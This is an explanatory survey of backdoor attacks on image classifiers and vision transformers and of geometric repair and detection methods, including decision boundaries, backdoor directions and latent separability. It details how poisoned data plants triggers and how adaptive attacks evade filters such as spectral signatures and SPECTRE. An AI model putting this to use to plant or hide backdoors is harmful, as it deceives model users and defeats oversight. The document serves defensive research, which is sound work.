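# Removing backdoors from fine-tuned models by changing decision boundaries and feature regions

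## What is a backdoor, and how does it cross a decision boundary?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern over a photograph, a slight distortion of the whole image or, in a language model, a phrase. In an image classifier, the planted behaviour is usually a wrong answer. The trigger makes the model assign any image to a single class chosen by the attacker, called the target class.

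An owner who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. One group of repairs is based on how the backdoor works inside the model. The trigger changes the numbers the model uses to represent the input, which moves the input across a decision boundary into the target class's region. A repair can move the boundary, shrink the change, or return the region beyond the boundary to the correct class.

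### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the basic attack in *BadNets*. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, labels the copies with the target class and trains the model on the mixture. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Using handwritten digits and a single bright pixel as the trigger, Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

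The attacker may need very few examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The trained model then identified more than 90% of faces with the trigger as the target person. The attack required no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training data.

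The model learns the rule because the trigger is the easiest way to fit the altered examples. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" contradicts the rest of the data, and only the sticker explains the label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested the reverse case in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. The attack mostly failed, even at 25% poisoning, because the model could classify those images by their content without the trigger.

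Five attacks recur in tests of repair methods:

- The BadNets patch replaces a small fixed area of the image with a fixed pattern, and the attacker changes the label to the target class.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture *k* (a cartoon, or random noise) into the whole image *x* by the formula *αk* + (1 − *α*)*x*, with a small *α* to keep it faint.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the image with a small, smooth warp, and its training data also include other, randomly altered warps with correct labels, so that the model responds to one particular warp.
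- The input-aware attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each image and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image.
- The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues poisons only correctly labelled images of the target class, after distorting them slightly so that their content is hard to classify and the model has to lean on the trigger.

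Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that BadNets and Blend were the attacks most commonly used in tests, while few papers tested clean-label attacks. A defence's good published results therefore often come from tests against fixed, visible triggers.

### Why a downloaded model brings the backdoor with it

An attacker can plant a backdoor after a model is first trained, either by poisoning a public dataset that others use for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) or by fine-tuning a model and uploading the result. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by fine-tuning ordinary pre-trained image classifiers for at most 20 passes through data in which 5% or 10% of the images carried a trigger. At the 10% rate, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network)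 reached 78.90% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 79.04% for an unpoisoned model. Yet the BadNets patch succeeded on 97.30% of triggered images, and the WaNet warp on 60.29%.

The backdoor is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it. Before using a model, people usually measure its accuracy on held-out examples, but this cannot reveal the backdoor because none of the examples contains the trigger.

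Adapting the model to a new task may not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs, kept the layers that extract visual patterns, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger. The accuracy of a comparison model adapted from a clean US classifier fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The trigger could still reduce accuracy after retraining on clean data, although it no longer gave an attacker full control over the answer.

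### What the defender has to work with

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, state the defender's usual position. The defender holds the poisoned weights and a small defence set of clean, correctly labelled examples, too few to train a new model from scratch. The defender has neither the trigger nor the poisoned training data, and does not know the target class. Ideally the defender would adjust the weights to minimise

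(error on clean inputs) + *λ* × (share of triggered inputs that go to the target class),

where *λ* sets how much the second term counts. Without the trigger nobody can compute that second term. Repair methods therefore differ largely in what they put in its place.

A defence can lower a model's accuracy more when its defence set is small. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, call 5% clean data the standard amount. They tested fine-pruning on a model with no backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs seldom activate, then fine-tunes what remains. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore hard to compare between papers that use defence sets of different sizes.

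No amount of clean data settles what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of another animal then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in models trained on ImageNet photographs that no attacker had altered. They concluded that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Their work was about finding poisoned examples in a dataset, but a method that repairs a model by changing its internal geometry seems to need an assumption too, about where in that geometry the backdoor sits.

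### How researchers measure a repair

Three numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct class after the defence. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under one protocol, calls recovered accuracy "robust accuracy", and *BDFirewall* (2025) calls it "poisoned sample accuracy".

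Turner and colleagues compute the attack success rate (ASR) only over inputs whose true class is not the target class. This is sensible because, if the target class is "aeroplane", an aeroplane image that the model still classifies correctly with the trigger present is not a successful attack. If such inputs were counted, a model with no backdoor that classified every input correctly would have an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes.

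Over the inputs outside the target class, every triggered input ends in one of three places, so

ASR + recovered accuracy + share sent to some other wrong class = 100%.

A low ASR makes high recovered accuracy possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and a defence damages a ten-class model so badly that it classifies every image as "frog". Its ASR is zero, but its recovered accuracy is only one in nine, about 11%, because frogs are the only one of the nine non-target classes it classifies correctly. The survey by Abad and colleagues reports a similar result in practice. The defences with the lowest ASR against a hard clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 (a version of the benchmark with 100 classes) achieved it by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. An earlier version of *BackdoorBench* describes the defender's aim as raising recovered accuracy by as much as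 ASR falls.

Clean accuracy would expose the frog model, but because it is an average over classes, it can miss severe damage to one class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a defence called D3 to a CIFAR-100 model with an input-aware backdoor. ASR fell to 0.05% and clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, which looks like an excellent repair, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equal classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes easily offset.

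A rise in clean accuracy can also have nothing to do with the backdoor. Xu and colleagues noticed that *BackdoorBench* trains its WaNet models without ever lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step), so the models stop short of the accuracy they could reach. They trained near-identical models with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor, and applied three defences that rely on fine-tuning, which raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When they changed the schedule so that the learning rate fell, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. Part of the gain on models trained without that change therefore comes from completing their training.

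### Features, margins and the boundary

A classifier's earlier layers turn the input into a vector of internal activations, called features. The head, a final linear layer, then turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. If *h* is the feature vector, the logit of class *c* is *w*<sub>c</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>c</sub>, where the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> set how much each feature counts for that class and *b*<sub>c</sub> is a constant.

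The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The model predicts a class when its margin is positive. The points in feature space with a positive margin form the decision region of the class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the margin is zero. The boundary between two classes is flat because both logits are linear in *h*.

The trigger shift is the features of the triggered input minus the features of the same input without the trigger. Averaging this shift over many inputs and scaling the result to length one gives the backdoor direction. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images step by step along this direction. The average probability of the target class began at about 7%, reached about 90% at six tenths of the full shift and came close to 100% at the end. Individual images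 crossed the decision boundary at quite different points. The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but it covers one attack on one small model and doesn't show whether warping or clean-label triggers behave the same way.

Suppose a model has two features, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The correct class A has logit 2*h*₁, and the target class T has logit −2*h*₁ + 5*h*₂, so T's margin over A is −4*h*₁ + 5*h*₂. A clean input of class A has features (1, 0), and the trigger adds (0, 1) to them.

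| Situation | Features | Logit of A | Logit of T | Margin of T | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | −4 | A |
| Triggered input, no repair | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | +1 | T |
| Weight 5 cut to 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | A |
| Trigger shift halved | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | A |

The trigger raises the margin by 5, from −4 to +1, so the model classifies the input as T. Cutting the weight on *h*₂ from 5 to 3 moves the boundary past the triggered input without changing the input's features. Halving the shift that the trigger causes in feature space keeps the input from reaching the original boundary.

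Neither repair changes anything for the clean input, because its second feature is zero. For the same reason, training on clean inputs like this one does not push the weight of 5 to change, which is part of why plain fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. Cutting the weight also makes the model misclassify a genuine member of T with features (0.5, 0.5), whose margin falls from +0.5 to −0.5. Halving *h*₂ for every input would misclassify it too. To keep it correctly classified, the defender would have to shrink the shift only where the trigger causes it, but the defender does not have the trigger.

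With a third class, stopping the attack does not always restore the correct answer, which is what recovered accuracy measures. Suppose class B has the logit 2.5*h*₂. The clean input still goes to A, and the triggered input still goes to T, whose logit is 3 against 2.5 for B. After the cut from 5 to 3, the triggered input has logits of 2 for A, 1 for T and 2.5 for B, so the attack fails but the input is wrongly classified as B. Halving the shift instead happens to restore the correct answer here, with logits of 2 for A and 1.25 for B.

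Some repair methods change the weights of the earlier layers, which moves the features, or the weights of the head, which moves the boundary, or both. Others train the model on triggered inputs labelled with the correct class, and training determines which weights change. In the example, the point (1, 1) would be labelled A, which would penalise the model as much for predicting B as for predicting T. The defender has never seen the trigger, so this approach also requires a substitute for it.

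## What shape does a backdoor take in feature space?

A defender who has never seen the trigger has to assume where it moves inputs in feature space. Most repair methods base that assumption on a geometric account of backdoors. In one account, all triggered inputs lie in a single flat region. In another, the trigger amounts to one direction in feature space. In a third, the target class's region extends close to clean inputs. Experiments support each account for some triggers but not for others.

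### The flat region behind a patch trigger

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, proved a theorem about triggers that overwrite part of the input. Such a trigger has a mask *m*, which is 1 at the positions it overwrites and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern *t*, which holds the new values. The triggered version of an input *x* is

(1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *t*,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers position by position.

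The paper illustrates the idea with inputs that have only three coordinates and a trigger that sets the third to a fixed value *z*<sub>t</sub>. The trigger moves (*x*₀, *y*₀, *z*₀) to (*x*₀, *y*₀, *z*<sub>t</sub>), so every triggered input lies on the plane *z* = *z*<sub>t</sub>, and every point on that plane is the triggered version of some input. If the trigger always works, the model must assign the whole plane to the target class.

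With more coordinates, let *A* be the diagonal matrix with *m* on its diagonal, and let *b* = *At*. The triggered inputs are exactly the solutions of *Ax* = *b*. By the theorem, this set is the only "hyperplane" of triggered inputs if the attack is complete, meaning the trigger works on every possible input (100% ASR), and precise, meaning no other mask and pattern has the same effect.

Wang and colleagues accept that real attacks rarely meet these conditions. Taken literally, the second condition cannot hold in any working classifier. A "trigger" that replaces the entire image with a photograph of an aeroplane also makes the classifier label every input an aeroplane, and so does the real trigger with one extra pixel fixed. Even without this condition, if a patch trigger always works, a whole flat slice of input space belongs to the target class.

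The word "hyperplane" is also inaccurate for most triggers. A hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it and is defined by a single equation, but *Ax* = *b* contains one equation for every number the trigger overwrites. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A 3 × 3 colour patch fixes 27 of them, leaving a flat set (an affine subspace) of 3,045 dimensions. Unlike a hyperplane, this set doesn't divide the space into two sides, so it can't serve as a decision boundary, and the theorem doesn't locate the boundary. Because a network's logits change continuously, the target class also extends some distance beyond the flat set, and training determines how far.

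Wang and colleagues looked at that extension in a small network trained on points in a plane, with a trigger that set the second coordinate to 0.6. The network classified points in a band around the line at 0.6 as the target class, and the band came closer to the ideal line as the poisoning rate rose from 7.5% to 15%.

The derivation uses only the way the trigger overwrites pixels, so it holds for any classifier but doesn't carry over to triggers that work differently. Blend doesn't fix the value of any pixel. As *x* ranges over all possible images, *αk* + (1 − *α*)*x* ranges over a slightly shrunken copy of the input space, and that copy has full dimension. A WaNet warp moves the image's content around and doesn't fix any pixel values either.

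Wang and colleagues attribute the flat regions that networks learn to activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In their backdoored ResNet-18, the trigger pushed the neurons that carried the backdoor onto the positive side, where ReLU is linear. Piecewise linearity can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also succeeded on at least 99.76% of triggered images in networks using each of three activation functions that are not piecewise linear. Wang and colleagues suspect that trained networks operate in nearly linear ranges even with these functions.

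Wang and colleagues also built a training method on this account. It resets neurons that are almost always on the positive side and discards the training examples that activate them unusually strongly. The method requires control of training, so it can't repair a finished model, but it does test the idea. They varied the size of the patch on CIFAR-10 images, and after the defence ASR was 1.07% for a 3 × 3 patch, 5.18% for 9 × 9, 32.27% for 15 × 15 and 99.82% for 20 × 20. The theorem applies to the 20 × 20 patch as much as to the 3 × 3 one. They attribute the failure to a patch that covers most of the image being very easy to learn, which has little to do with flatness.

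### From pixels to features

The same group then moved the idea into feature space to cover triggers that alter the whole image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) replaces the mask over pixels with a mask over neurons. In their account, a trigger sets certain activations to particular values, and the model then predicts the target class whatever the other activations are.

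The evidence for this version comes from plots rather than a theorem. The plots show features from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 models in three dimensions. The models contained six kinds of planted backdoor, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. Two axes show the main directions of variation among clean images, and the third shows the overall size of the activations in the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor. Most triggered inputs have similar values on the third axis.

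This is weak evidence for a flat region. The neurons on the third axis were chosen for how they respond to triggered inputs, so some regularity is expected. The plot also reduces many activations to one length, and vectors of equal length can lie anywhere on a sphere. Wang and colleagues' intervention is better evidence that the neurons matter. Using ten clean images per class, they searched for a mask and then flipped the sign of the activations it covered, which lowered ASR to 0.26% on average. That result is possible whether or not the triggered features lie on a plane.

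The linear head also limits how far the account can hold in the final layer. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the trigger sets *h*₂ to 1, so the margin of the target class T is −4*h*₁ + 5. This is positive only while *h*₁ is below 1.25, so an input with stronger evidence for class A stays in A despite the trigger. An infinite plane in feature space cannot lie entirely inside the target region unless the head ignores the other features when it compares the classes. At best, the part of the plane that real inputs reach lies inside the region.

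### One average direction

A simpler account drops the plane and keeps only the backdoor direction. Abad and colleagues compute it at a chosen layer, from clean images that the model classifies correctly, as

*d* = (*μ*<sub>trig</sub> − *μ*<sub>clean</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>trig</sub> − *μ*<sub>clean</sub>‖,

where *μ*<sub>trig</sub> and *μ*<sub>clean</sub> are the mean features with and without the trigger.

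The step-by-step experiment in the previous section tests this direction. Abad and colleagues moved each image's clean features to

*φ*(*x*) + *α s d*,

where *φ*(*x*) is the clean feature vector, *s* is the length of that image's own trigger shift and *α* is the fraction of the shift. (Their printed equation leaves out *s*, which the text defines.) Images differed most between *α* = 0.3 and 0.7. Beyond the full shift, up to *α* = 1.5, the probability of the target class stayed near 100%.

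The head explains why movement along *d* works. Split the target class's weight vector into a part along *d*, of size *v*, and a part at right angles to it. If an input's trigger shift is *δ*, its target logit rises by

*v*(*d*·*δ*) + (a remainder from the part at right angles).

Abad and colleagues found that *v* is large for the target class and small for the other classes. They assume that most individual shifts point largely along *d* and that the remainder is small because the feature space has many dimensions.

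The average shift can be misleading when individual shifts vary. In the two-feature example, if the trigger adds (0.5, 1) to one input and (−0.5, 1) to another, the average shift is still (0, 1). That average raises T's margin by 5, enough to move a clean input from −4 to +1. But the first input's shift raises the margin by only 3, so the attack fails, while the second input's shift raises it by 7. A defence that subtracted the average from both would leave +0.5 in the first feature of one input and −0.5 in that of the other.

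The direction towards the backdoor may also be much the same as the direction towards the target class. The model places triggered images in that class, so the mean difference can include whatever distinguishes the class in general. The interpolation curve cannot separate the two directions, because any path that ends deep in the target region would produce a similar rise. The formal definition doesn't separate them either, because Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all feature vectors that the head assigns to the target class, including those of every genuine aeroplane that the model recognises. Under that definition, a defender could not erase the backdoor region without erasing the class. The definition also complicates their finding that other patterns can reach the region after a defence has disabled the original trigger.

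Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theoretical reason why training picks out the trigger's direction. In their model, two classes form clouds of Gaussian noise centred at *μ* and −*μ*. An attacker takes a fraction *π* of one class, adds *αv* to each point (*v* is the trigger's direction and *α* now its strength) and changes the label. The classifier uses the sign of

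*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (*β*/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*.

With *β* = 0 the classifier is linear, and the poisoned points only shift a class average slightly, which tilts the flat boundary a little. If the classifier also learns *u*, the direction that best matches the trigger is *v*, adjusted for the noise, and the squared term then detects the trigger. To keep the same ASR with a hundredth of the poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger against the one that learns *u*.

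Their exact formulas fix *u* at its ideal value. When they instead trained everything together by gradient descent, *u* kept between 60% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. So one direction can account for most of the backdoor even when the boundary in input space is curved, and a check that looks only for linear effects would underestimate the trigger. ASR also levels off below 100% in this model because the clouds have tails, so the attack is never complete in the sense of the hyperplane theorem. When clean accuracy is 97.7%, ASR can reach at most 99.4%.

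### Directions in vision transformers

The choice of layer at which to measure a direction can matter. The repair method in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) rests on the hypothesis that a trigger's shifts line up in early layers for simple patterns and in deeper layers for more structured ones. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined this layer by layer in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*.

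A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a vector called a token. It adds one more token, CLS, and classifies the image from that token's final state. Each layer adds to every token's vector, and its attention part carries information between tokens. Karayalçin and colleagues took public backdoored models with twelve layers and averaged the trigger shifts at each layer, once for the CLS token alone and once for all tokens together. Because this requires the trigger, they present the work as analysis, not as a defence.

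They intervened in two ways. In the first, called steering, they added the average shift to clean images at one layer and subtracted it from triggered images. In the second, they removed the direction from the weights. If *r* is the direction at length one and *W* is a matrix whose output goes into the tokens, the new matrix is

*W* − *r r*<sup>T</sup>*W*,

which deletes the part of every output that lies along *r*. They applied this to the initial embedding and to the output matrices of every layer, so that none of them could write along *r* any more. The table gives their averages, in percent, for the 33 models whose original ASR was at least 90%. The steering columns use all tokens.

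| Dataset | Models | Shift added to clean images: ASR | Shift subtracted from triggered images: recovered accuracy | Direction removed from weights: ASR | Direction removed: recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 87.5 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 → 70.4 |

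Adding the shift was much better at imitating the backdoor than subtracting it was at restoring the right answer. The features only have to cross a decision boundary to activate the backdoor, but they must return to the correct region to recover the right answer. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap in recovered accuracy to the trigger damaging the image itself.

The strongest evidence that a single direction carries the backdoor comes from removing that direction from the weights, which brought ASR below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100. At 5% poisoning, Blend's ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% and recovered accuracy reached just 22.8%, so removing one direction was not enough for that model.

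The same experiments also suggest that the direction is not specific to the backdoor. The detailed CIFAR-100 results include a recall figure, which appears to be the share of genuine target-class images that the model still recognises. At 5% poisoning, removing the direction lowered this figure from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, an attack whose patch is optimised to excite chosen neurons. The TrojanNN model's overall clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%, because the target is one class in a hundred. If that reading of the figure is right, the TrojanNN model had stopped recognising the target class altogether, which would guarantee an ASR of zero. Recovered accuracy still rose to 55.7%, so the loss of the target class explains only part of the apparent success.

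The layer at which steering worked depended on the trigger. With fixed triggers such as BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN, adding the all-token shift worked from the earliest layers. This result is less informative than it looks, because a vision transformer's first step is a linear map of the pixels, so adding the average shift there is close to stamping an average trigger on the image. For triggers that vary with the image, such as WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP (which reduces the number of colour levels), one fixed vector could replace the trigger only after a few layers. This pattern fits the hypothesis in *Kill it with FIRE*.

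The CLS token showed the opposite order. Steering it had almost no effect in early layers and then began to work over a span of two or three layers. This happened earlier for WaNet, BPP and SSBA (which hides a different faint pattern in each image) than for the fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a faint disturbance within each patch separately, whereas a fixed picture looks different in every patch, so the model must first combine the pieces. The curves for a given attack were similar across datasets and poisoning rates. The best layer to repair therefore depends on the attack and on which tokens the repair changes, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has no single safe choice.

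### How closely the target class surrounds clean inputs

A trigger moves an input into the target class with only a small change, so that class might lie unusually close to all the others. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a pattern of this kind and used it to detect backdoored models. They took the plane through three clean images in pixel space and used the model to classify a 100 × 100 grid of points on it. In backdoored models, the three images' classes covered smaller areas than in clean models, and the target class filled much of the area around them. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the target class could take up 80% to 90% of the plot.

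Su and colleagues treat this as a sign that the decision boundaries of backdoored models lie closer together than those of clean ones. However, their two scores measure area, not distance to a boundary. The first is the share of the plot assigned to the three images' own classes, and the second is the entropy of the areas, which is low when one class dominates. The plots also extend far beyond the three images, so most of the points don't resemble natural photographs.

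The method worked well as a detector in most cases. Its detection quality is the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over seven attacks, this probability ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 across four combinations of dataset and network, and the lowest single result was 0.725. Some other attacks were exceptions. In WaNet models, the clean classes held more area than in clean models, perhaps because WaNet's training includes altered warps with correct labels. The entropy score did not detect Blend.

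By contrast, Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region is not near most inputs. They changed clean images slightly to make a backdoored ResNet-18 misclassify them, without specifying a wrong class. Such a change tends to cross the nearest decision boundary. The backdoor's target class was among the least frequent results, at only 1.03% for WaNet. Both findings can be true, since the target class may dominate the space farther from an image while another class is closest to it.

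Vision transformers gave a different result again. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning, the counts reported by Karayalçin and colleagues show that between 16% and 38% of the altered images ended in the target class, with WaNet the highest, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over the nine wrong classes. They also measured the cosine between these changes and the backdoor direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In CIFAR-100 models at the seventh layer, the average cosine for images that ended in the target class was 0.84 for BPP and 0.72 for WaNet, but 0.08 for the BadNets patch. A search for small changes that lead to the target class can therefore find the backdoor direction when the trigger is faint and spread over the image, but can miss it when the trigger is a visible patch.

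## Are triggered inputs always separate from clean ones in feature space?

A triggered input can fall in the target class's region without being among the genuine members of that class. Many defences assume that triggered inputs form their own cluster, separate from the clean ones. Researchers call this assumption latent separability, after the "latent" space of a model's internal features.

If triggered and clean inputs were separate in feature space, a repair could place a boundary between them. In the two-feature example, the triggered input lies at (1, 1) and a genuine member of the target class T lies at (0.5, 0.5). Cutting the weight on *h*₂ returned the triggered input to class A but misclassified the genuine member. A boundary at *h*₁ = 0.75 would put both on the correct side. If the two inputs had the same features, any head would classify them the same way, and the repair would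 have to change the earlier layers.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two methods from 2018 made the assumption popular. Both look for poisoned examples in the training set, which the owner of a downloaded model usually doesn't have.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a backdoored network gives clean and triggered inputs the same label because of different features. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. Their method trains a model on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. Within each class, it compresses these to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into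 two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so a further test has to decide whether one is poisoned. The most reliable test retrains the model without a cluster and checks whether the new model's predictions for that cluster match its labels.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering grouped 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% on raw pixels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues then repaired a model by relabelling the poisoned digits with their true classes and continuing to train it. Its error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work.

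Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced clustering with an outlier score. For each class, they find the direction *v* along which the features vary most, and give each example the score

((*φ*(*x*) − *φ̄*)·*v*)²,

where *φ̄* is the average feature vector of the class. They remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

The score works if *v* points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the two groups' means. The covariance of the whole class is then

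(1 − *ε*)Σ<sub>clean</sub> + *ε*Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> + *ε*(1 − *ε*)ΔΔ<sup>T</sup>.

The last term is the variance that the gap adds, and it shrinks with *ε*. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The gap this guarantee requires grows as the attacker poisons fewer examples, from about 7.7*σ* when 10% of the class is poisoned to 24.5*σ* when 1% is. The method may also succeed with smaller gaps, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

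In tests of the filter, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them, although one run left 57 of 250. It worked on many of the later layers but not on raw pixels. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

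*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an exception, an attack whose poisoned images carry correct labels and no visible trigger. The spectral filter flagged 135 of 800 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports poor separation for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, although Tran, Li and Mądry had tested single-pixel triggers successfully. Whether triggered and clean inputs look separate therefore seems to depend partly on the method of analysis.

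### Attacks designed to reduce the separation

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who controls only some training data could suppress the separation between triggered and clean inputs. Their attacks leave the correct label on some triggered training images, so the model can't fit the data with the rule "trigger means target class" and has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. The training triggers are also weaker and more varied than the one used at test time, so the full trigger still makes the model predict the target class despite the correctly labelled examples.

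They measured separation with the silhouette score. Each point scores (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the other group. The average over all points is near 1 for distant, compact groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the training set. SPECTRE is a 2021 defence that refines spectral signatures with more robust statistics.

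| Attack | Silhouette score | Removed by spectral signatures (%) | Removed by activation clustering (%) | Removed by SPECTRE (%) | ASR before → after SPECTRE and retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 → 0.8 |
| Input-aware | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 99.8 | 97.5 → 7.7 |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 93.6 → 1.6 |
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 89.0 → 5.7 |
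| Adaptive Blend | 0.11 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 76.5 → 69.0 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 → 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed almost all of the poisoned images from the ordinary attacks, which supports the assumption that triggered and clean inputs are separate in feature space. Activation clustering did much worse on the same models, but its failures there don't mean that the two groups overlapped, because SPECTRE could separate them. The adaptive attacks defeated every filter in the table.

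The results varied more elsewhere. In a VGG-16 network, spectral signatures removed more than half of the adaptive attacks' poisoned images. On traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images from the ordinary Blend attack, which was not designed to evade it.

Even the adaptive attacks did not completely erase the difference between poisoned and clean examples. Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples labeled as poisoned or clean, and it still found a direction along which the two groups differed, though they lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks. A defender without those labels would have trouble finding that direction.

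The adaptive attacks also made repair somewhat harder, but much less than they did filtering. Qi and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It cut ASR to 2.2% for the adaptive patch and 1.7% for the ordinary one, but did little against either version of Blend. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to guide the original, left an ASR of 9.5% for adaptive Blend and 19.5% for the adaptive patch, compared with 4.9% and 3.1% for the ordinary versions. NAD also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points in all four cases.

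### What a t-SNE plot can hide

Papers usually illustrate separability with a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay together. The plots show triggered and clean inputs as two distinct clusters for ordinary attacks and as one mixed cluster for adaptive attacks. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that such plots are poor evidence about distance.

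The method converts the distance *d*<sub>ij</sub> between two points into a neighbour probability,

*p*<sub>j|i</sub> = exp(−*d*<sub>ij</sub>²/2*σ*<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ<sub>k≠i</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>ik</sub>²/2*σ*<sub>i</sub>²),

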